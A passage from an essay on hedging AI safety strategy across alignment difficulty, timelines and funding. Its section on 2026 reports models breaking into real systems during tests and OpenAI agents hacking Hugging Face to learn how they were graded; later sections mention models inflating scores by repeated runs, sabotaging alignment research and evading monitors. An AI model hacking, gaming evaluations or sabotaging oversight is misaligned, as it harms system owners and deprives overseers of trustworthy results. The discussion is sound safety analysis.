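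Martin thinks this explains a complaint he hears among alignment researchers, that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities." It also means a funder can't hedge simply by paying for both sides. Work for a hard world might have to offset harm from some of the money spent on techniques for an easy one. Conversely, a campaign to halt AI would be very harmful if existing techniques were already good enough.

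Anthropic answers the pessimists by arguing that human feedback was a foundation for Constitutional AI and for much of its work on supervising models, and that more honest and obedient models are better at helping with safety research. If nobody can reach level 5 without passing through level 2, some of the harm is unavoidable on the way. But this is a stronger reason to develop a technique far enough to build on it than to spend another five years perfecting it for customers.

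Martin reports that Olah advises supporting any method beyond the present margin of safety research, meaning work that would reduce risk in some scenarios and that nobody would otherwise do. The second condition matters because companies already have a commercial reason to improve human feedback, so an extra safety researcher adds little to that work and shares in whatever harm it does. At the far end of the scale, replacing deep learning altogether looks unlikely. In 2023, when developers were using techniques from levels 2 and 3, following this advice meant supporting scalable supervision and interpretability.

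Martin was not sure this was right, and asked readers whether everything beyond the margin does more good than harm. The answer depends on how hard a person thinks alignment is. Someone who is fairly sure the difficulty is at level 8 or above may expect better supervision to give companies false confidence, and would do better to work on theory or on stopping AI development. For anyone less certain, Olah's advice seems sensible, especially for methods of detecting deception. These methods can still backfire if developers train a model until the detector stops raising alarms, since the model may only have learned to evade it.

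### Playing to your outs

Even when a technique can't do harm, the same amount of work may achieve far more at one level of difficulty than at another. A simple model makes the chance of success, q, depend on effort a minus difficulty d, both measured in the same units:

q = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

The chance of success, q, rises with effort along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The curve's slope is q(1 − q), as in Forethought's model of log-odds. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 0.25 to q when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.0475 when it is 5% or 95%.

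Someone might give easy alignment a 30% chance, intermediate 30% and hard 40%, and put the chances of success at 95%, 50% and 5% respectively. If a unit of effort is equally useful at every level, the easy world contributes 0.014 to its expected benefit, the intermediate world 0.075 and the hard world 0.019. Nearly 70% of the benefit therefore comes from the intermediate world, even though this person gives it only a 30% chance. Anthropic's decision to concentrate on the intermediate scenario follows the same logic.

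A pessimist should often aim at the intermediate world too. If the choice is only between the intermediate and hard worlds, work aimed at the intermediate one does more good as long as that world has at least a 16% chance of being real. In AI safety, "playing to your outs" means working on the worlds in which success is still possible, even if they aren't the most likely ones. The term comes from card games, where an out is a card that would still save a losing hand, and a player who needs one plays as though it were coming.

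An out can also be non-technical. If alignment is impossible, more alignment research adds nothing, but a campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence might have a 20% chance of success. A unit of effort on that campaign would be worth 0.16 on the same curve, over three times as much as in the hard technical case.

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, warned people against assuming convenient improbabilities. The arithmetic supports him when a plan needs more than one. A plan with a single helpful assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, such as that interpretability will turn out to be easy, is above the 16% threshold. If the plan also needs a company to gain a two-year lead, and that has a 20% chance too, the combined probability is 4%. Work on the plan then does less than a quarter as much good as work on the hard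 world it assumes away. A third such assumption lowers the probability to 0.8%, and work on the plan does less than a twentieth as much good.

People can easily lose count of the assumptions their plan depends on, because each one seems reasonable once they have accepted the others. Someone whose plan needs a slow takeoff, a cooperative government and honest models should multiply the three probabilities before calling the plan an out.

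### A logarithmic scale changes the answer

The S-shaped curve also seems to weaken an argument from the previous section, that technical researchers should prepare for a fast takeoff because so little work will get done in that case. If a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, it lies on the flat part of the curve. A reader raised this in the comments on the 2014 essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and Cotton-Barratt replied that it called for only a modest adjustment. He didn't find any of the arguments about difficulty very robust, so he preferred to spread his beliefs over a broad range. He found the S-shape plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, but in that case extra work probably does more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

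To see why, let z be total effort and D the difficulty, and suppose that the odds of success are z to D. Doubling the effort doubles the odds, and the chance of success is

q = z/(z + D)

This curve has the same S-shape as before on a logarithmic axis, but one more unit of effort is now worth (1 − q)²/D. For a problem of a given difficulty, that is 0.90/D when the chance of success is 5%, 0.25/D when it is 50% and 0.0025/D when it is 95%. A unit at 5% is therefore worth 3.6 times as much as one at 50%, whereas before it was worth about a fifth as much. Reaching 5% takes a nineteenth as much effort as reaching 50%, so each further unit is a much larger proportional increase at 5%.

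The reply holds when the chance of success is low because few people have worked on the problem, as in a fast takeoff, but not when it is low because the problem is hard. The value of another unit of effort can also be written as q(1 − q)/z. If two worlds have had equal effort and differ only in difficulty, z is the same in both, and the earlier comparison between 0.0475 and 0.25 applies again. A researcher can therefore reasonably prepare for a neglected fast takeoff and still choose not to work on the hardest alignment worlds.

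All of this assumes that people roughly know their chances. Someone who thinks their chance in a world is equally likely to be 5% or 50% should use the average slope, about 0.15, which is roughly three times the slope at 5%. This is another reason not to dismiss the hard worlds based on a guess.

### What researchers believed in 2026

Two people working on AI safety became more optimistic about alignment around the start of 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he expected current strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress.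 On the first success curve, that change cuts the value of another unit of alignment work by a factor of about four.

The optimists had several reasons. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up a good deal about human values before anyone tries to teach them those values. Models have also improved in small steps, which gives developers a chance to learn from failures and try again. Ryan Greenblatt, who is otherwise much more worried, said simple methods of using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected.

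Leike objects that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet. Hubinger and Greenblatt agree that the crucial test will be supervising systems smarter than people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation. They would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors. Russell and Garriga-Alonso could both be right about the science, because a company may fail to use a technique that works.

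Several incidents followed over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error by Anthropic's testing partner had left them connected. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents had also got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

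People disagree about how much these incidents reveal about alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see a crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, stress that the OpenAI agents worked together to cheat and acquire resources.

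The incidents are evidence against the lowest level of Martin's scale, at which models do the commonsense version of what people ask, but they are much weaker evidence about the higher levels. Anthropic found its four cases by searching transcripts, so they are the detectable kind of misbehaviour that Hubinger expects developers to be able to train away. But one of the four happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then widened the search to 481 million.

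METR provides the best outside check on how much is known. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the danger from misaligned models was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had previously rated it "very low". Anthropic's report first argues that the models have limited ability to do harm covertly. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because the models did well in alignment assessments, and that safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm.

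In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of how aligned the models are.

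If risk is low only because models are weak, it will not stay low for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

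Good test results don't show that alignment is easy either. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic says its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The 2026 evidence should make people more confident that today's models are manageable, but it should barely change their estimates of how likely levels 6 to 10 are for much stronger models.

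Hubinger's estimate is consistent with that. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier development. His call goes part of the way towards the alarm the company promised in 2023, although nobody had yet shown that the pessimistic scenario is real. Nate Soares (2026) objects in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company whose leaders acknowledge such a risk should be doing everything in its power to change the circumstances that make it race.

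Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic is great if the alignment problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if its methods can't. His post also covers a dispute over whether Anthropic would stop. In 2023 the company planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards. The critic Nathan Calvin says its current policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable, while Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. That flexibility does little harm if alignment is easy, but if alignment is impossible, a company's willingness to stop matters more than all its alignment research.

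## Bets that fail together

A company is least likely to stop development when AI arrives early and improves fast, because a rival could overtake it within weeks. Early arrival and fast takeoff also leave the least time for alignment research. Anyone who multiplies separate odds for timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty will therefore misjudge how likely each combination is.

### Early arrival and fast takeoff

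Forethought gives two reasons to expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. One is that AI could speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software can improve within weeks, while a factory takes years to build, and AI will probably automate the quicker kinds of work first. Superintelligence could come both soon and suddenly if better software alone is enough, but otherwise it will have to wait for chips. The other reason is that each gain in ability may take a great deal of money or time, in which case AI will reach human level later and also improve slowly afterwards.

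Simulations from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) show the same pattern. One measure of takeoff in the model is how quickly AI's skill at choosing experiments would, on its own, keep doubling the speed of research. Each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of runs where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Part of this link comes from the group's assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding also improves quickly at choosing experiments.

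Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure the link is real. If AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated a lot of computing power, and the first systems to reach the key thresholds will probably use it inefficiently. He suspects takeoff would then be extremely fast. The answer may depend on why AI is late. If every gain is hard to achieve, takeoff should be slow as well. But if researchers are missing one idea and find it in 2040, with enormous data centres already running, takeoff could take only months.

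Suppose someone gives early arrival a 40% chance, and fast takeoff a 50% chance overall but a 70% chance if AI arrives early. Early arrival with a slow takeoff then has a 12% chance, compared with 20% if arrival and takeoff speed were independent. Late arrival with a slow takeoff has a 38% chance instead of 30%. Advising current officials on how to respond as AI improves helps mainly if arrival is early and takeoff is slow, so the correlation makes it a worse bet. Treaties become a better bet because they do best if arrival is late and takeoff is slow.

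It is less clear how alignment difficulty relates to takeoff speed and timelines. A fast takeoff probably makes alignment harder, because weaker, trusted models are less useful for checking stronger ones when the gap between them is large. But if advanced AI arrives early, it will probably be built with today's methods, and Forethought sees an advantage in models that learn from human writing. Early arrival may therefore make the technical problem easier while leaving less time to solve it.

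### Many projects, one assumption

A funder who backs forty projects by different people using different methods has still made only one bet if all forty assume that future AI will resemble today's language models. If another kind of system replaced language models, tools for reading a language model's internal computations might stop working. Laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them might miss the new systems.

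If two projects each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If they are correlated so that both succeed 40% of the time, the chance of at least one success falls to 60% (50 + 50 − 40). The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a funder whose grants each do separate good can ignore the correlation unless it is risk-averse. The correlation matters when the projects are alternative ways to do the same job, because a second method of catching a deceptive model adds little if the first has already caught it.

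A shared assumption can produce these figures. Suppose there is a 62.5% chance that future AI will resemble today's. If it does, each project has an independent 80% chance of success, and if it doesn't, both fail. Each project then succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 40% of the time. A third project of the same kind raises the chance of at least one success only from 60% to 62%, and adding more can't raise it above 62.5%.

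Adding a project that has a 20% chance of success and is unrelated to the first two raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 68%. If the new project succeeds only when the shared assumption is false, the chance rises to 80%. Hedging between early and late arrival is attractive for the same reason. Only one of them can happen, so work aimed at one may be useful exactly when work aimed at the other isn't.

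Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures always coincide, that chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in ability. Three techniques that take few resources share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail.

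Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Under six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two still works. Neither can ensure that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

These are tentative judgements from theory, and some are shaky. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification, in which a person breaks up hard tasks for AI helpers, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Still, the arithmetic above fits their advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons.

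Such techniques can make AI systems less capable, though. One of the two with the fewest weaknesses is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so competing companies are unlikely to choose it. They think a well-funded public project might choose it.

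### Google's plan and its eight conditions

A plan can also depend on many assumptions at once. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, by Dickens, criticises "depth-first" plans, which follow one path to safe superintelligence and fail if any step fails. His example is Google's April 2025 plan, which he considers the best from a frontier AI company. He drafted the essay soon after the plan came out and finished it a year later, and says he isn't sure where companies' plans now stand.

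Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They focus on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they think could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safeguards that a company could add to current systems at short notice. To prevent misuse, Google would test models for dangerous abilities, then restrict access and protect the models from theft.

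The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train a model that has the intended goals. AI would help people judge answers they couldn't assess alone. For instance, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's work. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by treating the model like an employee who might be a spy. Google would restrict what the model could access, and monitoring systems that use little compute would pass suspicious behaviour to more thorough ones.

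Dickens lists eight conditions that the plan needs, and says there are many more.

| Condition | What Google's paper contains |
|---|---|
| Ability doesn't jump unexpectedly | An explicit assumption, but relative to computing power, data and research effort, not the calendar |
| There is time to develop new safeguards | A warning that time may be very short, so AI must speed up safety research too |
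| Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Thresholds for current and near-future models, with regular revision |
| Tests bring out dangerous abilities | An open question about how hard testers should try, and a warning that models may underperform on purpose |
| The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | A statement that only the first line of defence makes this kind of help possible |
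| Google spends enough computing power on alignment | A possible need for more investment, with the details left for later |
| AI able to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat | A warning of elevated risk, with monitoring and restricted access as protection |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | A chain in which each aligned system helps to align the next |

Most of the list holds up. The second condition already looks more demanding than it did in 2025, now that METR estimates Anthropic's research is moving at about twice its historical rate.

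Dickens is too generous about the fifth condition, which he praises because any one of three things would satisfy it. Shah and colleagues point out that preventing a misaligned model from causing severe harm doesn't make it try its best to align its successor. The model might also sabotage the research in ways that people would struggle to detect, so the plan's two lines of defence amount to one for this task.

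In another respect, he is too harsh. The last four conditions concern AI that does much of the alignment research, and Google's plan doesn't mainly aim to build such a system. If one failed, Google could still restrict access to a dangerous model and monitor it. But Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research, so a path all the way to superintelligence would need these conditions to hold.

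Dickens gives no probabilities. If each of the eight conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, each condition would need a chance of almost 99%.

The conditions aren't independent, however, which helps Google. If progress is gradual, developers are more likely to have time for new safeguards, to recognise dangerous abilities and to find weaker models that can help align stronger ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress is gradual, and each condition has a 98% chance of holding if it is and an 18% chance if it isn't. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is now about 77%.

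Positive correlation therefore helps a plan that needs every condition to hold, and hurts a plan that needs only one of several alternatives to work. For the two 50% projects, correlation that raises the chance that both succeed from 25% to 40% also lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 75% to 60%.

### Adding alternatives

Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, in which each later action works even if the conditions for the earlier ones are false. He would start with alternatives to the whole plan, because breadth matters most there, and then look for alternatives within each part. He thinks the broadest published plan is Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which considers four scenarios and how each could end well. Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", the scenario that Dickens thinks depends on the fewest conditions.

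A plan with few conditions can still have poor odds, as Dickens acknowledges in a footnote. *AI 2040* gave an international agreement to slow AI down at most a 15% chance. A plan with that single condition is less likely to work than one with eight independent conditions that each have a 90% chance of being met, which would work 43% of the time. It could still be a valuable alternative. If a halt would succeed in 15% of the cases where the eight-condition plan fails, the chance that at least one of them works is 52%. If visible failures of alignment made governments twice as likely to agree to a halt in time, that chance would be 60%.

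One reader of the essay asked what a breadth-first plan could look like. The reader thought that nothing would help if a single training run could make a model wildly superhuman in 16 hours without warning, and that otherwise people would have to build a chain of AIs that each align the next. A halt seems to be an alternative, at least when there is some warning, because it doesn't depend on the chain. Another reader suggested paying people to write stories about well-behaved AI for models to learn from. That would be cheap and wouldn't interfere with other plans, but it too works only if future AI learns from human writing.

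Google could reply that Dickens expects one paper to cover all the work the field needs. Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and say that governance is at least as important. They also think slower projects, such as applying mathematical proof to AI, are worth funding, but leave them out because a frontier company needs something it can use soon. This division of labour is reasonable, and Ord similarly advises individuals to specialise while the field as a whole hedges.

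They could add that they already look for safeguards that fail for different reasons. To detect misuse, they would combine checks on a model's internal activity with separate AI classifiers and human reviewers. They would also separate the people who attack the safeguards from those who build them, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. They admit, though, that existing research on combining such checks hasn't measured the benefit.

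These replies justify the paper's narrow scope but leave open what Google would do if a step in its main plan failed. That question matters most for the assumption that AI will keep developing along present lines. If progress stalls, much of Google's safety research will lose its relevance, but most of the danger will disappear too. Shah and colleagues think a switch to a different kind of AI is unlikely because current methods have attracted so much money and expertise, but they say they would "need to fundamentally reconsider" their approach if it happened. They could do that quickly only if others had already spent years working on alternatives.

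## Work that keeps its value, and money kept for later

Developing alternatives for years is expensive, and the world will probably never need most of them. A funder can also hedge by choosing work that stays useful if a forecast is wrong, or by holding money back until it is clearer what to spend it on.

### How much work transfers

Transfer is the share of its value that work aimed at one world keeps if a different world occurs. Ryan Greenblatt believes that work for early AI arrival transfers better to late arrival than the other way round. Suppose work for early arrival keeps 30% of its value if AI comes late, work for late arrival keeps 5% if AI comes early, and each does equal good in its own world. Work for early arrival is then better if the chance of early arrival is above 42%, compared with 50% if nothing transferred. For someone who puts that chance at 20%, work for late arrival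 is still better unless work for early arrival keeps at least 76% of its value if AI comes late.

Research on today's AI probably loses much of its value over a long wait. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. At a steady rate of loss, such research would keep 19% to 65% of its value after ten years. They expected influence over AI developers to fade faster, partly because other companies may take the lead. It would halve in under three years, leaving about 8% after ten.

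People stay useful in changed circumstances better than research results do. For example, an engineer who writes safety tests now might run a laboratory by 2045. Forethought makes the same point about whole research communities, which can move to other problems if AI takes longer than they expected.

Some work meant for an early arrival of AI could do harm if AI arrives late. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives the example of American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. They may hold China back if AI comes soon, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Ord also thinks people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs today's companies and governments.

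Work aimed at a late arrival of advanced AI can also be useful sooner than its supporters expect. Forethought includes supporting candidates for state office in this category, because winners can later move to more powerful posts. But states have so far done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI, so a state legislator may be able to help within a year or two.

### Slow work and Ord's discount

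If work for early arrival transfers better, that favours doing urgent work now and slow work later, but delay makes the slow work less likely to be ready in time. Suppose that founding a research field takes ten years. On a smooth curve through Ord's forecast, a field begun today has about a 55% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, and one begun in five years has about a 43% chance. Waiting therefore reduces the field's expected value by a little over a fifth. That loss may be worth accepting if the urgent work done in those five years is excellent, but not if it is ordinary.

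Money can't always make up for lost time. Twelve engineers may be able to write in a month the tests that one would write in a year, but twelve supervisors can't train a doctoral student in four months. A treaty can't be rushed this way either, because governments have to agree on what to count before they can build the monitoring equipment, and build it before they can test it in each other's data centres. Some of the philosophical problems behind alignment may need decades of thought, which is longer than any warning is likely to be.

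A better rule is to start now, even on a small scale, on the steps that nobody can hurry, and to postpone those that extra people or money could speed up later. For a treaty, this could mean testing monitoring equipment now and leaving most of the public campaign until voters are alarmed. For a research field, it could mean training a dozen future supervisors now and expanding once there is more money.

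Ord discounts a project's value by the chance that AI arrives before the project is finished, so slower projects lose more. With a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first, his five-year book keeps 80% of its value. On the same forecast, a three-year project keeps 90% and a ten-year project keeps about 55%.

The 80% figure assumes the book does all its good when the five years end. If the good came evenly over the following five years, and stopped when AI arrived, the book would keep about two-thirds of its value.

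Neglectedness can matter more than this discount, because a project can lose much more of its value as the field grows. If the AI safety field grew at the effective altruism community's historical rate of 10–25% a year, it would be 1.6 to 3 times as large in five years. With logarithmic returns, a project that pays off then would have to be 2 to 3.8 times as valuable as one that pays off now, compared with 1.25 times if only the deadline mattered.

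This counts most against slow projects that end up adding to what everybody else is doing, such as an ordinary doctorate. The penalty is smaller for a book that brings people into the field, because it causes some of the field's growth.

### Leaving the slow research to AI

Foundational research is slow, which is a reason to start early, but people may not need to do it themselves if AI systems can soon do it.

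AI companies are already handing some of their own research to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its use of agents up to October. The agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

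For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may explain part of the improvement. Researchers at OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

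A test of invention gave worse results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short.

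Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, so the result may not hold for long. In November, however, the two strongest public models were still below the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong (2026) tested them on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI has made much more progress in mathematics. In October OpenAI released a collection of new results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but mathematicians at least have a reliable way to find such errors. If a foundational question about alignment can be turned into a theorem to prove, it may be best to give it to AI.

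Much of alignment theory is harder to check than engineering or experimental science. An engineer can see whether a new training method raises a score, and a scientist can repeat an experiment. But someone assessing an argument about what it means for an AI to have a goal mostly has to judge it by thinking it through, and philosophers have rarely reached agreement that way. A model could produce a persuasive but wrong theory, or deliberately withhold a better one, and people might not notice.

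AI might help with this too, if experimental work gets automated first. Researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how often reviewers with AI help find them. They could also train a model on problems people can check, then test it on harder ones whose answers they have withheld. But these experiments would be misleading if a model behaved well only where it predicted that people would check.

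AI might redo two years of a human researcher's work in an afternoon, but it could also build on that work. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can give it to capable AI systems and ask them to continue. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

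Suppose a researcher is considering spending two years studying how AI systems form goals, and this work would be worth 1 if AI never did such research. It might be worth only 0.1 if AI can do the research unaided before the deadline. If AI can do it but needs good direction and checking, her work could improve a great deal of the research done by AI and be worth 5. With a 30% chance that AI can't do the research in time, a 50% chance that it can do it unaided and a 20% chance that it needs direction, the expected value is 1.35. Automation makes her work more valuable on average, although AI is quite likely to make it redundant. If her work were worth 2 instead of 5 when AI needs direction, the expected value would be 0.75.

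The answer therefore depends on whether AI would need her work. Clear statements of the problems, test questions with known answers and people who can recognise a bad argument would help to direct and check automated research, but a half-finished proof probably wouldn't. Even useful groundwork has to compete with more urgent work, such as monitoring the models that companies already use.

### When to spend the money

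If AI can do safety research, a funder that has saved its money could buy a great deal of research very quickly, but it would need a lot of money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers used up to $23,000. Giving 100 safety researchers the median amount for 250 working days would cost $60 million. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that usage measured this way has recently been doubling about every month. The best AI labour may not be for sale, since OpenAI's mathematical results came from a model that outsiders couldn't use.

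Cook and Corlouer's model gives one way to decide how much to save. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and spends it on research or on influence over how companies develop AI. Whatever it doesn't spend earns a return. Doubling a year's spending on research increases that year's progress by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence increases it by 15%. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

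U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a discount rate, set at 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes. The entries below give the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
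|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away at the time. Ord's median of 2038 was 12 years away when he published it, between the first two columns. The bottom row varies most because the curve is S-shaped. If success is hard and AI is coming soon, the funder has to spend heavily to have much chance, but with more time it can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

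The model also allows for a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. Spending 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI improved the result by 36%, compared with having no alarm. Spending 20% in the last year improved it by 56%. The prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, so it isn't a reason to spend little now.

A real alarm would be much less clear. Even after METR's November findings, forecasters disagreed about how soon superintelligence might come. At the 8.5% annual return that Cook and Corlouer assume for the long run, a dollar grows to about $1.50 in five years. If the funder has a 50% chance of recognising the critical period in time, saving that dollar is worthwhile only if a dollar spent in that period does at least a third more good than a dollar spent now.

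Other results in the model are less convincing. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader noticed that spending peaks after AGI's most likely arrival date and asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AGI arrives very early. In that model, money left over after AGI can still do good, which makes saving more attractive.

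Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent only a few minutes estimating some of them. They thought its biggest weakness was that it largely ignores research the funder doesn't pay for. Reserves can also disappear. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

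No single spending rate is settled, but spending slowly makes sense only if funders expect advanced AI to arrive late or are confident they will get a warning in time to act on it.

### Mission hedging

A funder that saves also has to decide what to invest in. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse, so that the funder has more money when money does more good. For AI safety, the usual suggestion is to buy shares in companies that would profit from unexpectedly fast AI progress.

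Suppose AI has a 25% chance of coming early, and a dollar does three times as much good if it comes early as if it comes late. A diversified portfolio turns each dollar into $1.30 in either case. AI shares turn it into $2.50 if AI comes early and $0.90 if it comes late, which also averages $1.30, but they would do 31% more good. If the shares instead returned $1.50 in the early case and about $1.23 in the late case, the average would be the same but the advantage would fall to 5%. A hedge therefore has to follow AI progress closely to be worth much.

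A detailed model from 2022 suggests that such a hedge is hard to find. One input to the model is how much AI progress varies from year to year. The estimated standard deviation was 18–20% based on industry revenues, about 15% based on benchmark scores, and only 4–9% based on forecasts of AGI. Another input is the correlation between AI progress and the hedge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A simple basket of shares seemed likely to reach 0.3 at best. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of only 0.17 with benchmark scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole.

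The model compared the hedge with a global portfolio of shares and bonds, bought partly with borrowed money. To beat that portfolio, the hedge needed a correlation of at least 0.25 if the standard deviation of AI progress was 20%, 0.3 if it was 15%, and 0.5 if it was 10%. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was high enough. The hedge did worse than a portfolio chosen for higher returns, even with optimistic inputs. The conclusion was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedging.

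In a rougher calculation, hedging with AI shares was worth an extra return of about 2% a year, although the best portfolio still put only 8% into them. The calculation assumed that if AI came early, AI shares would return 20% a year for ten years and money would be ten times as useful. But large swings in price reduce compound growth, and allowing for this turned the gain into a loss of about 1% a year. Assuming that money would be a hundred times as useful if AI came early turned the loss back into a large gain.

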